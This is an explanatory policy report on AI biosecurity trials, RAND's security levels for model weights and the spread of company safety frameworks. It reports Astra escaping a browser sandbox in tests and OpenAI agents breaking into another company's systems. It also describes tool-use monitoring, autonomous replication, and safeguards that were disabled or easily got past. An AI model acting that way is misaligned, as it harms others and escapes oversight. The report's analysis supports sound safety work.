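One explanation for the laboratory result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that this explanation lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They say a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher.

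In DNA assembly, the harder case, the models were partly at fault. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the problem seemed to be their physical lab work.

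But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their final attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the rate based on the original count. This is an upper estimate, because some of the others might have failed at the bench even with the right materials and method. Both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, which suggests that AI gave its users little advantage at a stage where it should have been strong.

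Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. SecureBio develops and licenses tests for this danger, so it has some stake in the answer, but that doesn't change the errors recorded in the notebooks.

Newer models still have trouble with whole projects. *LABBench2* (2026) notes that models had overtaken people on an older set of DNA assembly questions, though it repeats earlier cautions about how well that human score was measured. Its own version requires a complete design. On a similar test, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. It failed to solve 14 of 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. It seldom lacked basic knowledge and more often missed checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely, which are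 what a novice is least able to supply.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful than they had at first, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

### The forecasts

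The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the outcome was known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

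Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small, but it is still a reason to be wary of relying on specialists' intuition about what beginners can do in their field.

The forecasters were more clearly wrong about the success rate than about the effect of AI. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 completions in the AI group, but there were four. The forecast rise from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25. The trial made an effect that large look less likely but did not rule it out, because 2.25 is still inside the confidence interval.

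Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and re-estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%. The trial is unusually useful to policymakers because experts have said in advance how much a worse result would raise their estimate of the risk.

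### Objections

The trial can fairly be criticized for using models with their safety classifiers switched off, which no ordinary customer gets. But this gave AI its best chance to help, which makes the lack of a clear benefit more convincing. Switching the classifiers off may also have mattered less than one would expect. In the computer study, which used models with their usual safeguards, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

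The age of the models is a more serious problem. The trial tested mid-2025 models that people have largely stopped using, and the paper came out in February 2026. GPT-5 arrived only in the second half of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Forecasters who knew the first result expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, but forecasters had been wrong the first time. According to MATS's *Active Site*, a page recruiting research fellows, the nonprofit expects detailed data from a new novice trial in 2026, but those results do not appear to be public yet.

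Others object that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model first, and trained people may have posed a danger for years by the time novices succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had trained scientists. But novices far outnumber experts, so even a small improvement could greatly increase the number of people capable of harm.

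Trials with experts would be harder to run, because experts differ more from one another than beginners do and success in original research is harder to define. AI may have limits in the laboratory even for professionals. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That finding concerns ordinary science, however, and is little evidence of how much AI would help a trained person with one specific gap to fill.

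The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and let participants treat the tasks as separate exercises. A real attacker would first have to obtain the equipment, then combine all the tasks into one project.

### Who used the result

Researchers have made the clearest use of the trial so far. SecureBio and RAND reused the transcripts, the forecasters revised their estimates, and Active Site went on to a second trial. In November 2026, OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 everyday laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, reasoning that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of real experiments. The benchmark came after the trial and fits its lesson, but OpenAI could easily have reached the same view by itself.

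The trial's paper cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the report came too early to use the published result. The 2025 decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI on stricter biological safeguards also came too early. Influence on later decisions is hard to trace, because staff at six developers had helped with the trial and could have acted on its findings without citing them. OpenAI, at least, did not treat the result as a reason to drop its "High" classification.

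The trial mainly made the standard of evidence more precise. Anyone who now infers from a benchmark that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work has to explain why that inference failed in 2025. Researchers can also compare later models with a baseline of about 7% without AI. But one trial hasn't made laboratory evidence a condition of releasing a model. Companies may also use the result to demand proof of uplift before they take precautions, which would lower the standard for safeguards while appearing to raise the standard for evidence.

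Running a trial before every release is hardly practical. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, and developers typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. The author writing for METR proposes trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still reliable, and wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them. If a trial then revealed a danger, a company could tighten the protections on a model it still controlled, but not on an open-weight model.

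## RAND's levels for protecting model weights

A developer also loses control of a model when somebody steals its weights. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain that copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Theft also saves the attacker nearly all the expense of building a model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), or under $7 for a million words.

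RAND announced the report on 30 May 2024 in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure*, after an interim version in 2023. RAND paid for the work with "gifts from RAND supporters", whom it does not name, so outsiders can't tell whether AI companies or their investors contributed. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, co-author Dan Lahav is chief executive of a security company, and such companies stand to gain when developers spend more on security.

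### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government security specialists. The companies that later cited the report had therefore helped shape it.

The team listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine groups. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromising suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. The team usually included a method only if it found a real case of its use. It also included some methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

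RAND then sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill. Experts rated each attack method from 1 to 5 for each category, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Because each rating covers a single operation, the ratings understate the danger of repeated attempts. If one attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The ratings are rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND settled on a "center of mass" of their opinions instead of calculating an average.

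Each security level is the protection needed against one category of attacker. RAND generally put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 attack methods were feasible only for the two strongest categories of attacker, so a company could be well protected against criminals and still have no defence against these eight methods.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Independent layers of defence |
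|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups making a low-priority attempt | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacking gangs, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
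| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of attacks a leading state cares about most | 8 |

RAND was less confident about the top of the scale. It defines each of the first four levels as "likely" to stop its attackers, but says only that somebody could plausibly claim SL5 would stop most of its attackers. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

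### From level 2 to level 3

To move from SL2 to SL3, a company has to add protection against insiders. At SL2 it keeps its weights only on servers, encrypts them, guards the data centre and logs who uses them. Staff sign in with hardware keys, and outsiders review the defences. This is mostly good industry practice applied without gaps. But an employee with a legitimate login might still take a copy of the weights, because SL2 doesn't try to stop insiders.

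At SL3 the company assumes the attacker may already be inside. It moves the weights onto dedicated machines and lets fewer people access them. Those people work through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights difficult to copy, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also watches continuously for unusual activity, plants decoys to expose intruders, and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, giving the team access to its designs and code.

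Anthropic made a similar move when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires.

Another control, which Anthropic considers more experimental, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the files are so large. A thief could copy out one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary but expected to make them tight enough to help even if an attacker had otherwise broken in.

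RAND expected costs to rise steeply with each level. It thought SL4 would reduce productivity and convenience much more than SL3, and that some of the work for SL5 could take years. For its own move, Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work, and reported 5.2%. It published its planned controls in October 2024, when many were already in place, and said seven months later that it had met the standard. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had done this "at reasonable costs", but did not say how much it had spent.

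### Which rules cite RAND

Google has made the clearest use of the levels. It published the first version of its safety framework in May 2024, the same month as RAND's report. The next version, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February, added a recommended security level for each dangerous capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, says its levels are "generally aligned with" RAND's.

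Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, this level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2, which earlier versions of the framework recommended. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. RAND did not design its levels for these last two cases, but Google uses the levels as "the most useful reference in this area".

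This passes the timing and citation tests. It also partly passes the decision test, because the levels determine how much protection Google's written policy recommends for each danger. But Google adopted only RAND's goals (the attackers to be stopped), not its lists of measures. RAND had allowed for this by writing that the lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 while using very different defences.

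RAND's influence on Anthropic is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to follow existing guidance on securing weights "where appropriate", and lists RAND's report first. But Anthropic had discussed two-person approval in July 2023 and published a policy with rising safety levels that September, well before RAND's final report. RAND cited the 2023 policy and designed its own levels to fit such frameworks. When Anthropic explained how it had followed existing guidance, it named several older industry and government standards but not RAND's report.

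In February 2026, Anthropic quoted RAND's report to explain why it was replacing some of its firm commitments with goals it could reach alone. RAND had written that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The report influenced Anthropic's decision to promise less, or at least helped Anthropic defend it. Anthropic also promised ambitious research into stronger security, and had started it by April.

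The connection to RAND is weaker in texts linked to the EU. METR's *Safety Security Framework* is a sample framework, with no legal force, written in the terms of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An early version called for security that met "at least RAND SL3", but the summary in the August 2025 version says only that security measures "must be robust". The code itself, published in July 2025, asks developers to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. This closely resembles RAND's SL3, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the idea came from RAND.

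US officials have at least paid attention to RAND. The agenda for a July workshop on AI data centres (NIST, 2026) included a RAND talk on an SL3 standard and another group's talk on SL5. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published the same month, uses supercomputer security as its starting point. The draft carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). However, the workshop agenda does not show that NIST has adopted either standard, and the draft is not yet final.

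Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ joined US and other allied agencies in issuing *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which Anthropic's policy lists alongside RAND's report. The guidance came out in April 2024, about six weeks before RAND's final report, so it could have drawn only on the interim version.

### Whether practice followed

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to narrow which insiders the security standard covers. According to Anthropic, the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

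The change is larger than it sounds because the footnote counts anyone as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A junior engineer with the right permissions would count. The excluded employees are therefore those best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, so ASL-3 is a weaker standard than SL3 despite the matching number.

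This doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed under the old wording. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data also hinder employees with access, and Anthropic said it would strengthen its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. But the company changed the standard at the last minute and then judged for itself that it had passed. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make that judgement.

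Anthropic says that third-party auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 security controls and suggested important improvements, but it didn't publish their reports. It also holds several general security certificates, but these don't show whether an attacker with a given level of capability could steal the model weights. The company acknowledged in May 2025 that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

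Even less is public about Google. It says it tests its security by simulating attacks, but it doesn't commit in its framework to an independent assessment of the level reached. The GovAI review found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google can also go ahead without the recommended level if its security matches that of other companies with similar models, even if their security is weak.

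Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine developers' information security as well as their models, using confidential records and interviews with staff. An auditor could then confirm a claim such as "we meet SL3" without publishing details that would help an attacker. They recommend that audits of the leading developers rely less on the company's own statements than even the best current audits do. Until such audits exist, there is only limited evidence that security has improved, although there is good evidence that written security standards have risen.

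No theft of a leading company's closed weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed. This is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most serious state attacks. RAND counted one, arguably two, earlier leaks of leading models, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the leaked copy apparently came from someone the developer had trusted with it, not from a break-in.

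### Work on the highest level

Several groups have since tried to make SL5 achievable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The programme would give the US government and companies the option of SL5 if it became strategically important, without requiring every developer to adopt it now.

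The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is writing a standard and a technical plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies. The task force's leader, Lisa Thiergart, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028, and MATS reports that her team is building mock data centres in coordination with frontier developers. This work is closer to practice than citing a security level in a policy, but the mock data centres don't protect real weights.

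Some RAND researchers now doubt that a company can reach the highest level by improving an ordinary data centre. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside". They sketched a purpose-built site with fixed software, no networking and very few people inside.

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a full SL5 design that, it said, engineers could build today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. It doesn't simply reverse RAND's 2024 verdict, because it is for running finished models, mainly for national security and emergency response. It doesn't cover training or the daily work of researchers who keep changing a model and need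 access to it. Still, it weakens the argument Anthropic had relied on six months earlier, that SL5 is out of reach for every purpose.

A project at Oxford is studying how governments and companies could work together to put such standards into practice. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, Open Philanthropy paid for it, and its leaders include Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The project addresses a gap in RAND's 2024 report, which covered only what companies could do themselves, even though reaching the report's highest security level would probably require a government's help. According to its announcement, the project will produce recommendations, but no documented use of them has turned up.

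### Cost and fit

The main objection to the levels is that they would slow research for an uncertain benefit. Some of RAND's experts wanted companies to give at most a few dozen people access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Google argues that higher security for models that help with cyberattacks is probably not worth the "costs to innovation", because defenders can use AI too and society can adapt.

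AI data centres also differ from the office networks that most security tools protect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring may not handle the volume of data, and that shutting machines down to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time. It recommends adapting an established standard until one exists for AI.

These costs are a good reason not to demand SL5 for every model. They are a weaker argument against SL3, since Anthropic reached something close to it with about one employee in twenty working on security. Google's case for stopping at SL2+ on weapons is also questionable. Google argues that the groups a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it, but a skilled criminal gang could steal the weights and sell them to those groups or post them online.

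Another criticism is that weights are the wrong thing to protect. A rival can learn a company's training methods by hiring its engineers, or imitate a model by training another on its answers, which is called distillation. RAND acknowledged that code, training data and the misuse of ordinary access also matter, but left most of this outside the report's scope. It did include distillation among its 38 attack methods, and SL3 limits how many requests one set of credentials can make, but that limit does little against someone with thousands of accounts.

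Weights are nevertheless unusually easy to defend. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, points out that the files are too large to memorise or pass on in conversation, as someone could with an idea. A thief has to move terabytes of data, which gives the defender a chance to detect the theft.

The benefit to society also depends on what other developers do. Google says its recommended levels would have "limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. If one company reaches SL4 while a rival keeps an equally capable model at SL2, an attacker can steal the rival's model instead.

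## METR and the spread of company safety frameworks

RAND described how to protect a model but did not specify when a company should move up a level. METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, had already suggested a way to decide. On 26 September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which proposed that a developer state in advance which dangerous abilities its current protections could handle and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous.

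The developer picks a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and decides which protections a model beyond it would need. It tests its models regularly for early signs of that ability. If a model crosses the threshold before the protections are ready, the developer halts. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that companies kept their promises, and it didn't want companies to change the policies in a rush or in secret.

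The kind of halt depends on which protection is missing. In METR's example, a model can guide a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon. If the developer can't stop users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't stop thieves from taking the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and stop developing more models with such abilities until its security improves.

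METR hoped the idea would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. People who think catastrophic abilities are close can expect the tests to trigger a halt soon, while those who think they are far off can expect no interruption. Both groups need the tests to be accurate, and METR warned that the science of such testing was very new.

It also suggested an escape clause, since cautious companies might slow down while careless ones raced ahead. A company could continue past its limit if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

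### A threshold crossed

OpenAI reached a threshold of this kind in August 2026 with its Astra model. The highest level of danger in the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is "Critical". For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified good enough protections.

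On 7 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

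Based on further tests, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In other expert-led tests, it broke out of a browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the host computer.

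By then OpenAI had added protections that it considered sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also monitored Astra whenever it used tools. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

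The threshold caused only part of the delay. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and cited both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

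The halt was also narrower than the rule seemed to require, because some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI had not decided in advance what protections a Critical model would need. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision. OpenAI followed only half of METR's idea, because it named the danger beforehand but worked out much of the response afterwards, under pressure to release the model. This was still enough to delay an important product.

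### How other companies came to adopt it

| Date | Step | What developers promised or had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause if protections fell behind capabilities |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Limit deployment or development according to risk |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Test for critical capabilities and plan protections |
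| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Set thresholds and publish a framework by February 2025 |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Write and follow a framework, and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework |

Anthropic published its policy a week before METR published its proposal, so the proposal can't have prompted the policy. But METR had already been advising several parties on such policies. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, as METR was then called, for its expertise on testing when it announced the policy, and credited it with originating the approach that inspired the policy. This acknowledgment is the best evidence of METR's influence at any step.

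METR and Anthropic were already connected through the researcher Paul Christiano. METR credits him with much of the proposal's intellectual content, and he was then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Politicians were also interested. METR's proposal links to a speech by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and to a press release from a California state senator, almost certainly Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park that November, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies.

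OpenAI followed in December, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Anthropic says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies "within a few months". That timing fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight. The British request gave both companies another reason to adopt such policies. Google DeepMind placed its framework within a wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", the British government's term.

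OpenAI borrowed from its competitors. It says in the 2025 version of its framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. It also uses METR's phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" without crediting METR. The phrase means a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and survive in the wild. So METR's idea reached OpenAI at least partly through rival companies.

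The largest expansion came from a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without further protection, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) says these commitments contain the core elements of the earlier company policies, and cites METR's proposal as a source for those elements. It isn't documented whether METR helped draft the Seoul text.

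The deadline made a visible difference. Only three leading developers had frameworks before Seoul, but METR counted twelve companies with them shortly after the Paris summit. Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the summit. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit, reported on the company's framework as part of its progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. METR had supplied a design that companies could copy, but most did so only after governments had publicly asked for frameworks and set a deadline.

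Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in 2024, though in looser terms than the Seoul commitments. Pistillo notes that 17 of them committed to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout a system's life.

### What the laws took over

Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have made developers write safety protocols and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. A developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

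The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

The EU went further. A draft of its code of practice required companies that signed it to adopt and implement a "Safety and Security Framework". Under the final version, they may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must explain their criteria to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the code is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. The code comes closest to turning METR's halt into a legal duty, although the company still proposes the criteria.

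Anthropic, like GovAI, says that company frameworks helped to shape all three sets of rules. Anthropic has an interest in being seen as a pioneer, but the claim is plausible because the rules closely resemble the frameworks, and legislators had few other examples of rules for dangers that had not yet occurred. METR predicted in 2023 that companies' experience with such policies would become "immensely valuable" for later regulation. METR's own influence on the rules appears to have come mainly through the companies that tried its idea.

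Companies now write separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU code, and Anthropic has a similar document. OpenAI says it will keep the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore weaken its voluntary promises and still meet its legal duties.

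### How long a task AI can complete

A threshold is only useful if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. This is especially hard for autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks without help. According to Anthropic's 2024 review, its first policy used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, METR published a way to summarize a model's performance on such tasks as a single number, the time horizon.

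METR timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took them from a few seconds to many hours. It then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people had needed. The model's time horizon is the length of task at which its chance of success is 50%. If that length is h and a particular task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

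chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and b is 0.86. It would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 24 minutes, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with two hours of somebody's work. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can usually score, unlike much of what people do in an office.

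METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour by early 2025. That August it estimated a little over two hours for GPT-5, and OpenAI published the estimate in the model's system card. By February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten hours, but the uncertainty ranged from several hours to several days because the model failed too few of the tasks to show precisely where its limit was.

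Governments use the same unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written to inform them, describes the progress of software agents by how long the work would take a person, and Britain's AI Security Institute has applied the approach to hacking. For an official with no technical background, "an hour of a programmer's work" is easier to understand than a benchmark score.

However, companies have not made the time horizon a trigger for protections. A model would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement if it made possible a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. METR's measure can help a company judge how close it is to such a threshold, but a company could accept METR's number and still disagree with METR about what to do.

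### Which promises to halt have survived

Anthropic's promise has changed most. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's 2023 policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. In May 2025 the company still presented *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

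*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's general promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix for commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic has also made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, as it was before it wrote any policy.

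Anthropic gave three reasons for promising less: it could not meet the strictest requirements alone, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade others to act. On biology, the quick tests still could not show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", but the results remained ambiguous, partly because better models had appeared before the trial ended. This was probably the Active Site trial. If so, research meant to raise standards also helped Anthropic explain its reduced commitments.

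Competition explains Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause better than ambiguity does. Anthropic had added protections when it faced the same kind of uncertainty in May 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". METR had anticipated this argument in 2023, but its escape clause would have required a company to admit that its own work had become unsafe.

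According to Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily have thought the policy bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One reader replied that employees had explicitly said this more than a dozen times and had urged people to hold the company to it.

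Anthropic did add ways for outsiders to check its work. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to let independent experts review the report with few or no redactions. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Outsiders may now learn more about the danger, but they have less reason to expect Anthropic to halt in response.

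OpenAI has kept its promise to halt at the Critical level, and the Astra case shows that the promise has some force. But in 2025 it added its own clause about rivals, under which it may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These are real restrictions, but unlike METR's clause, they don't require OpenAI to say that it is doing something unsafe.

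In the same revision, OpenAI gave less attention to autonomous replication, METR's original concern. It had tracked this ability as part of a broader category with its own risk levels. It moved the ability to a list of subjects for further research, for which no threshold triggers a halt, because it considered the theory of how harm would occur too immature. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle that through its other policies.

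Google never relied as heavily on a promise to halt, and its framework allows security that only matches its rivals'. According to Semafor, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

### A standard or a substitute for regulation

People were already arguing about this in the month after METR published its proposal. Some readers feared that politicians would treat company policies as a good alternative to regulation, or to an immediate worldwide pause. On 26 October 2023 METR edited the text to say that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". That month Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while scaling policies were a concrete first step that needed public support.

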